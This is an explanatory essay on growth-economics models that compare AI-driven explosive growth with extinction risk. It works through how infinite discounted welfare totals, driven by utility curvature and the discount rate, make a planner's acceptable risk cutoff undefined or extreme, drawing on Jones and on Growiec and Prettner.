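# Infinite welfare totals in models of AI-driven explosive growth and extinction risk

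## What does the planner add up, and how does the total decide whether to accept AI risk?

Growth economists have begun to ask how much risk of human extinction is worth accepting for the prosperity that advanced AI might bring. In their models, they add up human wellbeing over all the years of a future with advanced AI and a future without it, then compare the two totals. If AI makes the economy grow fast enough, the total with AI can be infinite, depending on what they include in it. The comparison then breaks down or gives an extreme answer.

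A *social planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the highest expected wellbeing for humanity as a whole, chooses whether to accept AI. Without AI, consumption per person (the goods and services someone uses in a year) grows for ever at a yearly rate g0. With AI, everyone dies at once with probability δ; otherwise, consumption grows at a faster rate, gA. Jones (2023) set out this problem in *The A.I. Dilemma*, and Growiec and Prettner (2026) use the same gamble in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Jones links the growth to the danger because he sees an AI strong enough to transform living standards as also the kind most likely to threaten humanity, so the planner cannot have the faster growth without the risk.

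In this gamble, the planner cannot wait or first spend money on making the AI safer. Jones grants that delay may be the best policy while the risk can still fall, and thinks the calculation applies once nobody can lower it further. Whether to accept that remaining risk is a narrower question than whether to build the AI now.

### Wellbeing in a single year

The planner first needs a number for how well a person's year goes. *Flow utility*, u(c), is wellbeing per person per year as a function of yearly consumption c. Most economists in this literature give it the CRRA form (for "constant relative risk aversion"):

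u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

The exponent γ is the *curvature* of utility, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. An extra dollar adds wellbeing in proportion to c^(−γ), so doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar if γ is 1 and quarters it if γ is 2. With log utility, the case γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to flow utility, whether the person goes from $20,000 a year to $40,000 or from $20 million to $40 million. Flow utility has no ceiling if γ is 1 or below, but if γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last and flow utility approaches a ceiling.

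In ordinary economics, γ describes how much people dislike financial risk and how willing they are to shift consumption between years. The planner uses the same parameter to decide how much extinction risk to accept. Growiec and Prettner warn that those attitudes may be a poor guide to that decision. They run their calculations with γ (which they write as θ) at 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2, a range they think comfortably covers the reasonable estimates.

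The planner also has to assign a value to extinction, and by convention being dead is worth zero. Jones calls this a free normalisation, since any other number would have served, but the utility of living then has to be set relative to zero. Without the constant ū, setting γ = 2 makes flow utility −1/c, which is negative however rich people are, so the planner would prefer extinction to even the best life. With log utility and today's consumption set to 1, also without ū, a present-day life would be worth exactly zero, the same as death. Adding a large enough ū raises the whole curve so that living has positive value. Growiec and Prettner achieve the same thing by measuring consumption in multiples of bare subsistence and setting utility to zero at that level.

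### What a year of life is worth

Nobody can observe ū directly, so Jones infers it from what people pay to avoid dying. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, a sum economists call the *value of a statistical life*. Jones takes $10 million as typical for a 40-year-old American with another 40 years to live, or $250,000 per remaining year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth a little over six times annual consumption, which Jones rounds to 6.

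In symbols, the value of a year of life is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the wellbeing from a year of living. Dividing it by u′(c), the wellbeing from one more dollar, converts it to dollars, and dividing by c converts the dollars to years of consumption. If every dollar were equally valuable, v would be 1, but v is higher because the first dollars a person spends, on food and shelter, matter much more than the last, and someone who dies loses all of them. With log utility, v(c) = ū + log c. At today's consumption of 1, the logarithm is zero, so v = 6 means ū = 6. With γ = 2, the same evidence gives ū = 7.

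This step assumes that the figure of 6, which comes from people weighing small risks to themselves, also applies to the risk that everybody dies together. Jones points out that such a planner treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of extinction, and that many people instinctively disagree. Growiec and Prettner suggest this is because other people go on having children when individuals die, but nobody does after extinction. If they are right, 6 is too low for extinction risk and makes the gamble look better than it is.

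### The discount rate

The planner adds up flow utility over all future years but gives later years less weight. Utility t years from now counts e^(−ρt) times as much as utility today, where ρ is the *discount rate*. Total welfare, per person alive today, is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) dt, from now to infinity

In Jones's model, the rate ρ is impatience plus mortality minus births, or impatience minus population growth. (Jones uses ρ for impatience alone; here it stands for the net rate.) Impatience, which means caring less about wellbeing simply because it comes later, raises ρ. Mortality also raises it, because deaths leave fewer people to enjoy the later years. Births lower it, because the planner counts everyone alive at each date and births add to their number. In Jones's baseline, impatience minus births is 1% a year and mortality is another 1%, so ρ is 2%. At that rate, wellbeing 35 years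 away counts half as much as wellbeing now, and wellbeing a century away counts about a seventh as much.

This number is hard to determine. A planner who cared about average wellbeing but not population size would leave out population growth. Growiec and Prettner add that impatience can stand for several things at once, including short-sightedness, fear of one's own death and a view about fairness between generations. They try values from 0.2% to 5%.

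### The risk cutoff

Write W0 for total welfare without AI, and WA for total welfare with AI if humanity survives. The gamble yields WA with probability 1 − δ and zero with probability δ, so its expected value is (1 − δ)WA. The planner accepts when that exceeds W0, which happens whenever δ is below

δ* = 1 − W0/WA

The *risk cutoff* is the largest one-off probability of extinction that the planner will accept in exchange for the AI. The cutoff is 50% if the AI would double total welfare, and 20% if it would raise total welfare by a quarter. It depends only on the ratio of total welfare with the AI to total welfare without it, so the size of today's population and the units of utility don't affect it. Adding a constant to every year's utility does change the ratio, which is why the evidence on the value of life matters so much.

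A shared example, close to Jones's baseline, puts numbers on this. Today's consumption is c0 = 1, a year of life is worth v(c0) = 6, the discount rate is 2%, and growth without AI is 2% a year. With AI it is either 10% or 30%. Under log utility, flow utility after t years of growth at rate g is 6 + gt. The discounted sum of a constant 6 is 6/ρ, and the discounted sum of gt is g/ρ², so

W = 6/ρ + g/ρ² = 300 + 2,500g

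| Growth per year | From living at today's standard | From growth | Total | Risk cutoff δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no AI) | 300 | 50 | W0 = 350 | – |
| 10% (AI) | 300 | 250 | WA = 550 | 36% |
| 30% (AI) | 300 | 750 | WA = 1,050 | 67% |

So the planner would accept a more than one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for growth of 10% a year, and a two-in-three chance for growth of 30%. Jones gets 35% for 10% growth with γ = 1.01, which is nearly log utility.

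For log utility the cutoff simplifies to (gA − g0)/(ρv + gA), where v is the value of a year of life today. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths might double v to 12, which lowers the cutoff from 36% to 24%. With v left at 6, halving the discount rate to 1% raises the cutoff from 36% to 50%. A lower discount rate gives more weight to the distant years, when the two growth paths are furthest apart. It also means the planner has more future to lose, but with log utility this effect is smaller. Growiec and Prettner find the same pattern in their own calibration, where the tolerable risk at 10% growth under log utility is 13% with a discount rate of 5% and 68% with a rate of 0.2%.

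Half of what growth contributes to each total comes more than 84 years from now. By then, consumption per person is about 4,400 times today's level if the economy grows at 10%, and about 85 billion times if it grows at 30%. The 67% depends on the assumption that each doubling of consumption still adds 0.69 to a person's wellbeing at such levels.

### How likely is explosive growth?

*Explosive growth* means growth many times faster than the historical 2% a year, and 30% a year is a common threshold. Some theorists reserve the term for growth whose rate keeps rising. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive that it requires the feedback from better technology to faster research, and from higher output to more research funding, to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simulation, full automation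 of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a *singularity*, in which consumption becomes infinite at once or within a finite time, in less than six years. Growiec and Prettner expect roughly 20–30% a year after full automation, because output could grow as fast as the stock of computing hardware. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) cite similar claims from people in the industry. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei talks of 10–15% a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner talks of 30% and beyond, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect the economy to double, perhaps repeatedly, in the 2030s.

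Moll and Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a baseline. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that growth is limited by "weak links", the tasks that only people can do and that hold back total output however cheap everything else becomes. If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% by 2075; if the whole economy automates the way the computer industry did, incomes become infinite, but not until about 2060. When Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to suppose that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the forecast for growth by 2050 was still only 3.5%. The scenarios for 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*,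 by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), range from less than half a percentage point of extra growth to 15% a year, which covers most of this disagreement. So far, measured growth has not departed from its historical pattern. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes part of the 4.3% annualised growth in the third quarter of 2026 to AI investment, but growth was 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, and the average since 1947 is 3.1%, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, also found nothing unusual in productivity over the year to that quarter.

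### Why the rule needs finite totals

Dividing W0 by WA makes sense only if both are finite. In the log-utility example, both are finite at any constant growth rate, because flow utility rises linearly while the discount weight shrinks by the same proportion every year, which eventually outweighs the rise in utility. This result depends partly on the choice of γ. If utility is less curved than the logarithm, rapid growth can outpace the discounting, so Growiec and Prettner must require ρ to exceed (1−γ)g to treat a total as finite. If the AI future fails this condition, WA is not finite and the planner cannot compute the ratio.

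## How fast must growth be before discounted welfare becomes infinite?

The growth rate needed to outpace discounting depends on both the discount rate ρ and the curvature of the utility function γ, because curvature determines how fast utility grows as consumption grows.

### Deriving the condition

Set today's consumption to 1 and let it grow at rate g for ever, so that consumption after t years is e^(gt). If γ is not exactly 1, flow utility in that year is

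u(c_t) = ū + e^((1−γ)gt)/(1−γ)

Multiplying this by the discount weight, e^(−ρt), gives the contribution of year t to the total:

ū e^(−ρt) + e^(((1−γ)g − ρ)t)/(1−γ)

The term with ū shrinks at rate ρ and adds up to ū/ρ, which is finite at any positive discount rate. The term that comes from consumption has two opposing rates in its exponent. Take γ = 0.5 and growth of 10% a year. Utility from consumption then rises by 5% a year, while a discount rate of 2% takes away only 2% a year, so each year contributes more than the one before and the total is infinite. With growth of 3%, utility from consumption rises by only 1.5% a year, the contributions shrink, and the total is

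W = ū/ρ + 1/((1−γ)(ρ − (1−γ)g))

If the two rates are equal, every year contributes the same amount, and infinitely many equal amounts still add up to infinity. So the total is finite only if

ρ > (1−γ)g

This is the *convergence condition*. If γ is above 1, the right-hand side is negative and the condition holds however fast the economy grows. Log utility also gives a finite total at any constant growth rate, as the shared example showed. Only a γ below 1 can cause trouble, and it does so once growth reaches ρ/(1−γ):

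| Curvature γ | Threshold growth at ρ = 0.2% | At ρ = 2% | At ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 4% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.7% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 or more | none | none | none |

At γ = 0.5 and ρ = 2%, even the 4–5% growth that Moll and Imas suggest as a baseline would make discounted welfare infinite if it lasted forever. At γ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2%, ordinary growth of 0.7% a year is enough, so the total is infinite even in the future without AI. The value of a year of life doesn't affect these thresholds, because it changes only ū.

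The total starts to rise well before growth reaches the threshold. With γ = 0.5 in the shared example, the total is 400 at 2% growth, 600 at 3%, 1,000 at 3.5% and 4,200 at 3.9%. The risk cutoff rises with the total. It is 33% if AI raises growth to 3%, and 90% if AI raises growth to 3.9%.

Small changes in curvature matter just as much when growth is fast. At 30% growth, the total is 1,050 under log utility, about 1,180 at γ = 0.99, 3,300 at γ = 0.95 and infinite at γ = 0.93. Nobody can measure γ finely enough to tell these cases apart. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1, in line with most estimates of how individuals treat risk. They keep the lower values partly because the decision may fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, who may be unusually willing to gamble.

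### The interest rate and the growth rate

Economists often state the same condition as a comparison between two more familiar numbers. Suppose someone gives up a little consumption today, lends it at interest rate r and spends the proceeds in a year's time. The proceeds have grown by r. But by then the person is richer, so each unit of consumption adds less wellbeing, by a proportion γg, and impatience takes off a further ρ. The lender breaks even when

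r = ρ + γg

Substituting this into the convergence condition gives r > g. Since ρ is net of population growth here, r is too. Acemoglu (2016), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, keeps population growth, n, as a separate term, so the condition becomes ρ − n > (1−γ)g, or equivalently r > g + n.

The same condition determines whether the whole stream of future income has a finite price today. If income grows at rate g and buyers discount it at rate r, the price is finite only if r exceeds g. In the shared example with γ = 0.9, growth of 10% implies an interest rate of 11%, so the price is finite, but growth of 30% implies an interest rate of 29%, so the price is infinite. Each extra percentage point of growth raises the interest rate by γ points, so growth can overtake the interest rate only if γ is below 1. Under log utility (γ = 1), the interest rate is always 2 points above the growth rate, and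 with γ = 2 it would be 62% when growth is 30%.

Today's bond yields can't show whether the condition holds, because r is the rate that would prevail in an economy growing at gA forever.

Acemoglu derives the condition differently, using the *transversality condition*, which rules out plans in which a household with an infinite horizon keeps saving and never spends what it has saved. It requires the present value of the household's wealth at a future date to approach zero as that date gets later. In steady growth, wealth grows at g and the household discounts it at r, so its present value shrinks only if r exceeds g. With constant growth and CRRA utility, the transversality condition is therefore the same inequality as the requirement that total discounted welfare be finite.

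An economy in which output is proportional to capital shows what goes wrong when the inequality fails. Growth theorists call this the *AK model*, and Growiec and Prettner's fully automated economy is close to it, because machines can replace labour and people can keep building more machines. The return on capital, r, is then fixed by technology. Acemoglu (2009), in *Economic Growth Lecture 8*, solves for the path of capital in this model. With a constant population, the solution implies that the best plan is to consume the following fraction of the capital stock each year:

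(ρ − (1−γ)r)/γ

With ρ = 2% and γ = 0.5, that fraction is 1% if capital earns 3% a year and 0.1% if capital earns 3.9%. At a return of 4%, the fraction is zero and growth has also reached 4%, the threshold in the table. At any higher return, the formula gives a negative number. When the return is 4% or more, any plan to start spending heavily at some date can be improved by starting later, but a planner who always waits never consumes anything.

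Koopmans found the same endless postponement in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, one of the founding papers of the field. In that model, which has no continuing technical progress, zero is the lowest discount rate for which a best path exists. If the planner gives weight to a growing population and the net discount rate falls below zero, delaying the reward for the initial sacrifice a little longer is always better. When consumption per person grows at rate g and γ is below 1, the minimum rises from zero to (1−γ)g.

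### Why growth theorists could take it for granted

Growth theorists have known about the problem since at least the 1960s, and they usually deal with it in a sentence or a footnote. In his lectures, Acemoglu first assumes, for the model without growth, that the discount rate ρ exceeds population growth n, and notes in brackets that there would be "otherwise infinite utility and not well behaved equilibrium". When he adds technical progress, he replaces this with a stronger assumption, ρ − n > (1−γ)g.

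Rebelo (1990) states the condition in a footnote to *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, and explains that if it fails, households are indifferent among a set of feasible paths because every one of them gives infinite utility. Rebelo assumes without further comment that the equivalent condition holds in all the paper's other models. The paper lists McFadden (1967) among earlier studies of similar linear economies.

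Jones and Manuelli (1990), in *A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth*, prove that a best plan exists if utility cannot grow faster than discounting shrinks it, even on the fastest path the technology allows. This condition limits how fast utility could grow if people reinvested nearly everything, regardless of how much they actually reinvest. They compare it to a condition that Brock and Gale (1969) used for economies with technical progress in *Optimal growth under factor augmenting progress*. To show that some such limit is necessary, they construct an economy in which output is proportional to capital and people consume a fixed share of it. If that share is small enough, total utility is infinite. They also note that no restriction is needed when γ is above 1.

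These authors wanted to explain why some countries grow faster than others, and at the growth rates they had in mind the assumption costs almost nothing. It becomes demanding only when growth is explosive:

| Growth for ever | Curvature needed if ρ = 2% | Discount rate needed if γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | anything above 0 | above 0.6% |
| 10% | above 0.8 | above 3% |
| 30% | above 0.93 | above 9% |

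At 2% growth and a 2% discount rate, any curvature in utility makes the total finite, so economists can agree on that even if they disagree about γ. At 30% growth and the same discount rate, the total is infinite for part of the range of γ that Growiec and Prettner consider reasonable. With γ = 0.7, the total would be finite only if the planner discounted so steeply that wellbeing eight years from now counted half as much as wellbeing today.

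Growth theory also assumes that growth continues forever. Nobody believes this literally, even of 2% growth, but the assumption does little harm when the convergence condition holds comfortably. With γ = 0.7, ρ = 2% and 2% growth, the contribution from consumption halves every 50 years, so what happens in the year 3000 hardly affects the total. At 30% growth, the same contribution doubles every ten years. The years after any given date then outweigh all the years before it, so the planner's decision depends entirely on the distant future, where economists trust the model least.

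Growiec and Prettner state the condition for a finite total both without AI and with it. They assume growth of 1.75% a year without AI and between 5% and 40% with it. At γ = 0.7, the total without AI is finite only if the discount rate ρ exceeds about 0.5%, so their lowest rate, 0.2%, violates their own assumption. They tabulate 20 combinations of AI growth and discount rate at γ = 0.7, and only three give a finite total with AI. The other 17 give an infinite total, including 10% growth with a 3% discount rate, which falls exactly on the threshold.

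### Growth that keeps speeding up

So far growth with AI has been fast but constant. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, survey models whose outcomes range from slower growth, through a permanent rise in the growth rate, to growth that accelerates without limit. For the accelerating cases they borrow two terms from Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a *Type I* explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a *Type II* explosion, output becomes infinite at a particular date. The total with AI then depends on γ as follows:

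| Growth with AI, continuing for ever | γ below 1 | γ = 1 (log utility) | γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at gA | finite if gA is below ρ/(1−γ) | finite | finite |
| Growth rate rises without bound (Type I) | infinite | depends on how fast it rises | finite |
| Consumption infinite from date t* (Type II) | infinite | infinite | finite |

If γ is below 1, any Type I explosion makes total discounted welfare infinite, because a growth rate that rises without bound eventually passes ρ/(1−γ) and stays above it. If γ is above 1, the total stays finite because flow utility is bounded above.

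Under log utility, extra growth in one year raises flow utility by the same amount in every later year. The total can therefore be written in terms of growth rates alone:

W = ū/ρ + (1/ρ) ∫ e^(−ρt) g_t dt, from now to infinity

Total discounted welfare is finite if the discounted sum of the yearly growth rates g_t is finite. Suppose the growth rate itself rises exponentially at rate k, so that g_t = g0 e^(kt). In continuous time, the sum becomes an integral, which equals g0/(ρ − k) if k is below the discount rate ρ and is infinite otherwise. At ρ = 2%, total welfare is infinite if the growth rate doubles about every 35 years or faster.

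The required acceleration is surprisingly gentle. Under log utility, what matters is whether the growth rate keeps compounding. A growth rate that starts at 2% a year and doubles every 35 years reaches 15% after a century and 30% only after 135 years, yet total discounted welfare is infinite. Constant growth of 30% from the first day gives a total of 1,050. If the growth rate instead started at 2% and rose by one percentage point every year, it would pass 100% within a century, but the total would be only 1,600, because exponential discounting eventually outweighs a steady rise.

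Aghion and colleagues show how it could in their first example, where machines take over every task in producing goods, so output is the level of technology multiplied by the capital stock. Better technology makes each machine more productive, and a fixed share of output goes into new machines, so the capital stock grows faster as technology improves. The growth rate of output eventually rises in proportion to the level of technology, which makes k equal to the rate of technical progress. At ρ = 2%, technical progress of 2% a year would be enough to make the total infinite under log utility, even if research did not speed up.

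### Consumption that becomes infinite by a fixed date

In their second example, Aghion and colleagues assume that research is fully automated, so better technology and higher output feed directly into more research. They reduce this loop to an equation in which the level of technology, A, grows at the rate A^φ. If φ is positive, the growth rate rises with A, and A exceeds every finite number before the date t* = 1/(φA0^φ), where A0 is its level today. With φ = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

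They also argue that machines need not take over every task. If tasks can substitute for one another to a moderate degree, automating half of the tasks in production and half of those in research can be enough, provided new ideas raise output strongly. In a note on a copy of the paper, Jones concedes that the last step of the published proof is wrong and credits Philip Trammell with a correct one.

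Near t*, consumption in such a model behaves like (t* − t)^(−a), where a is 1/φ if consumption is proportional to A. It matters whether total welfare is already infinite by t* or becomes infinite only afterwards. For γ below 1, utility from consumption behaves like (t* − t)^(−a(1−γ)), and its total up to t* is finite if a(1−γ) is below 1. With φ = 1, this total is finite for any γ between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.2 and γ = 0.7, a(1−γ) is 1.5, so the total is already infinite by t*.

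Under log utility, total welfare up to t* is always finite, because the logarithm of consumption rises slowly even as consumption explodes. Suppose φ = 1 and t* is 35 years away, close to when incomes become infinite in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Consumption doubles in the first 17.5 years, doubles again in the next 8.75, and so on. With the shared example's values, welfare over those 35 years comes to 172, only about 8% more than the 159 that ordinary growth of 2% would give.

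The rest of the infinite total comes from the period after t*. If consumption is infinite from then on and flow utility has no ceiling, flow utility is infinite at every moment, and no discount rate can make the total finite. Under constant growth, by contrast, a high enough discount rate always makes the total finite. With γ above 1, flow utility stays at its ceiling after t*.

### Limits to growth

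Growiec and Prettner regard infinite output as physically impossible, and Aghion and colleagues list several bottlenecks that could prevent it. Some essential tasks may resist automation, and others may barely improve even with AI. Both could be weak links of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe. For example, computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but thermodynamics limits the efficiency of power plants. Ideas may also become so hard to find that φ is zero or negative, which would stop the growth rate from rising.

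If such limits eventually bring growth back to normal, the convergence condition holds again, because it depends only on long-run growth. But the planner can still accept a high risk of extinction when the total is finite. If AI brings 30% growth for 50 years and growth then returns to 2% forever, the risk cutoff under log utility is 56%, compared with 67% if the 30% growth never ended. With γ = 0.7, both totals are now finite, but the planner would still accept a 96% chance of extinction.

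## What does a model recommend when welfare is infinite?

The planner accepts AI when the expected total with it, (1 − δ)WA, exceeds W0. If WA is infinite and W0 is finite, this holds for every extinction probability δ below 1, because any positive fraction of an infinite total is still infinite. The planner would therefore accept even a 99.9999% chance of extinction, and would refuse only if extinction were certain, because the expected total would then be zero.

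The shared example reaches this point if γ is 0.7. The total without AI is 371, but growth of 10% or 30% with AI is above the 6.7% threshold, so the total with AI is infinite and the planner accepts any risk short of certainty. If the discount rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the total without AI becomes infinite too. Both totals are then infinite whatever the risk, so the planner has no grounds for choosing between them, even if the AI is perfectly safe.

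The total without AI can also be infinite while the total with AI is finite. This happens when AI is certain to kill everyone at a known date, even if it makes growth faster, because only the years before that date count. The planner then rejects AI, no matter how rich people would become before then.

| Total without AI | Total with AI, if humanity survives the gamble | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| finite | finite | accept if δ is below 1 − W0/WA |
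| finite | infinite | accept any risk short of certain extinction |
| infinite | finite | reject, even if δ is zero |
| infinite | infinite | none |

### Growiec and Prettner's results

All four verdicts appear in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which Growiec and Prettner first circulated in March 2025 and revised in April 2026. In the paper's scenario without AI, growth stays at 1.75% a year and nothing threatens humanity.

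For each combination of curvature, discount rate and AI growth, they ask how large a risk of immediate extinction the planner would tolerate. They add a 0.003% chance that the AI turns lethal after 50 years, which hardly affects the answers. With γ = 0.7, the largest tolerable risks are:

| Growth with AI | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | not defined | any risk | 40% | 22% |
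| 10% | not defined | any risk | any risk | 56% |
| 20%, 30% or 40% | not defined | any risk | any risk | any risk |

Where the table has "any risk", Growiec and Prettner print "TAI" (transformative AI), meaning that the planner builds it whatever the risk. The risk the planner accepts depends heavily on the curvature of utility, γ. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts any risk with γ = 0.7, up to 45% with log utility, and only up to 0.28% with γ = 1.5, the value Growiec and Prettner consider realistic.

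They also value a year of life less than Jones does. Their published cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level at which they set utility to zero. With γ = 0.7, that makes a year of life worth 3.2 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones. Raising 3.2 to 6 would lower the 56% in the table to 42%, but it wouldn't change any of the "any risk" or "not defined" cells, because the value of life doesn't affect whether a total is finite.

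### Just below the threshold

The last column jumps from 56% to "any risk" because the growth rates are widely spaced. At a 5% discount rate, the threshold is 16.7% growth. The same equations give a cutoff of 89% at 15% growth, 96% at 16% and 99% at 16.5%. The cutoff rises continuously to 100% as growth approaches the threshold, so crossing it makes almost no difference to what the planner does.

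As the growth rate rises, more of the welfare comes from the distant future, when people are far richer. At 10% growth, about half of the total with AI arrives in the first 35 years, by which time people consume about 30 times as much as today. At 15% growth, half arrives after year 139, by which time consumption is a billion times today's level. At 16%, half arrives after year 347, by which time consumption is about 10^24 times today's level. The 96% cutoff is finite and comes from a well-behaved formula, but it depends on how much people would enjoy being that rich.

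### Certain extinction at a known date

Growiec and Prettner also suppose that AI is certain to kill everyone, and ask how long it would have to wait for the planner to build it anyway. Their equations give these waiting times in years for γ = 0.7:

| Growth with AI | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | never accepts | 143 | 62 | 43 |
| 10% | never accepts | 82 | 40 | 29 |
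| 20% | never accepts | 49 | 26 | 20 |
| 30% | never accepts | 36 | 20 | 16 |

At a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the planner prefers about 20 years of AI followed by certain extinction to an endless future of ordinary growth. Consumption per person rises about 440-fold in those 20 years. Because γ is only 0.7, the utility from that consumption grows 9% a year before the 3% discount, so the twentieth year adds more than three times as much to total welfare as the first. Without AI, each year adds about 2.5% less than the one before. With log utility, the planner would need about 42 years of AI before extinction to make the same choice.

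Both welfare totals in this comparison are finite, because the AI future stops after 20 years and the total for the future without AI converges. So infinite welfare alone can't explain why the planner is willing to trade away the human future.

In the first column, the total without AI is infinite, so the planner refuses AI even if it would bring 40% growth for a million years before killing anyone. The switch to refusal comes abruptly, when the discount rate falls to 0.525% and the total without AI becomes infinite. At 30% growth, a planner with a discount rate of 0.53% accepts AI that is certain to cause extinction after 88 years, while one with a rate of 0.52% refuses it no matter how late extinction would come.

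The most patient planner has the same preferences in both tables, but has no verdict in the first and always refuses AI in the second. The results differ because humanity might survive forever after adopting AI in the first table, but not in the second. That possibility makes total welfare infinite with AI as well as without it, so even a tiny chance of surviving forever is enough to turn a refusal into no verdict.

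A tiny chance of survival can make a less patient planner switch from refusing AI to accepting it. With a discount rate of 1%, AI growth of 10% and an AI that is certain to kill everyone after 50 years, those 50 years are worth only 41% as much as the future without AI, so the planner refuses. If there is instead a one-in-a-million chance that the AI never kills anyone, expected total welfare is infinite and the planner accepts.

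### Extinction at an unknown date

A model can also treat extinction as certain to happen eventually, but at an unknown date. Growiec and Prettner point out that a constant yearly risk of extinction has the same effect on the total as raising the discount rate by that amount. This makes it harder for the total to be infinite, but even a high risk may not prevent it. With γ = 0.7, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, the expected total would be infinite even if humanity faced a 5% risk every year for ever, and so survived for 20 years on average. The chance of surviving for centuries is minute, but the utility of consumption in those centuries grows faster than the chance of reaching them shrinks.

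Growiec and Prettner seem to overlook this in one of their results, where the yearly risk of extinction rises with consumption towards an upper limit. For γ = 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.2%, they conclude that the planner rejects AI however low the limit is, because the total without AI is infinite. But at 30% growth the total with AI is also infinite unless the limit is above 8.8% a year, so below that level the entry should be "not defined". Their conclusion does hold in another version, where the risk rises without limit and eventually outweighs any constant rate of growth.

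Dangers unrelated to AI are probably too small to change the results much. Growiec and Prettner put humanity's expected survival at a few hundred thousand years or more if only natural risks count, and 10 to 100 times shorter with nuclear and biological weapons. Even an expected survival of 5,000 years would add only 0.02 percentage points to the discount rate. The yearly risk would have to exceed 0.325%, or about 1 in 300, to make the most patient planner's welfare total without AI finite.

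Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticise the assumption, shared by these models, that stagnation is perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, they argue, further development can reduce the danger by speeding up technical solutions and by making people rich enough to pay for safety. But adding risk to the world without AI could have a perverse effect in Growiec and Prettner's model. If the yearly risk is 0.5% with or without AI, the patient planner's total is finite without AI but still infinite with it, so the model's answer changes from "not defined" to "any risk".

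### Longer lives

In all these examples, the total is infinite because utility has no ceiling. Jones describes another way the total can become infinite, even with γ above 1. If AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year while births stay the same, the population grows faster for ever, and the net discount rate falls by half a percentage point.

At Jones's baseline discount rate of 2%, that still leaves plenty of discounting. But Jones also considers a more patient planner, whose rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. Even with γ = 3, this planner accepts a 91% risk of extinction if AI brings an immediate singularity, and Jones finds much the same with 10% growth. Lowering the planner's discount rate by another 0.05 percentage points would bring the rate with AI to zero. Total welfare would then be infinite with AI and finite without it, so the planner would accept any risk of extinction.

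Jones checks whether this depends on the population growing forever. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, the population eventually doubles and then stays constant. A planner who does not discount accepts a risk of up to 50% for this outcome. So without permanent population growth, longer lives can justify a large risk, but not every risk.

### Is the model wrong, or the preferences?

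Jones finds that when γ is 1 or less, the cutoff for an immediate singularity is 100%, and writes that this "strikes me as unappealing". Jones then works mainly with γ above 1, as much of macroeconomics does. A repugnant conclusion is weak evidence against a model if the reader accepts everything that led to it. Koopmans, though, thought economists should let such conclusions guide them. He considered optimal growth too unfamiliar a problem for anyone to choose a criterion comfortably in advance, so he favored working out what each criterion recommends before choosing one. That approach counts strongly against a criterion that recommends a 99.9999% chance of extinction.

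A better argument that the model is defective doesn't depend on intuitions about how much risk is too much. Suppose engineers could cut the risk of extinction from 99% to 1% at no cost. Anyone who values survival would want them to do it. But if WA is infinite, 1% of it and 99% of it are both infinite, so the planner is indifferent.

The same problem affects how much consumption the planner would give up for safety. With log utility, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With γ = 0.7 there is no such figure, because total welfare is infinite with or without the risk, and it stays infinite even if people give up 99% of their consumption.

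Delay also stops mattering when the welfare total is infinite. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a forum post that builds on Jones's paper, adds a six-month pause for safety research to a model with finite totals. Depending on the parameters, the pause raises the value of the future by up to 3.27% or lowers it by a fraction of a percent. With an infinite total, even a thousand-year pause would make no difference, provided humanity still had some chance of getting the AI afterwards. The planner therefore accepts a 99% risk only when the alternative is to give up AI for ever, because an infinite total gives no reason to hurry if waiting is also an option.

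The best defence of the model is that its planner is acting on a strong assumption about wellbeing, γ = 0.7. With that curvature, each doubling of consumption adds 23% more wellbeing than the doubling before. At 30% growth, consumption doubles every 2.3 years. Someone who really believed that γ = 0.7 and that the growth would last should think the AI future enormously valuable. Someone who is horrified by the 99% doesn't believe one of these assumptions, and should change it rather than fault the calculation.

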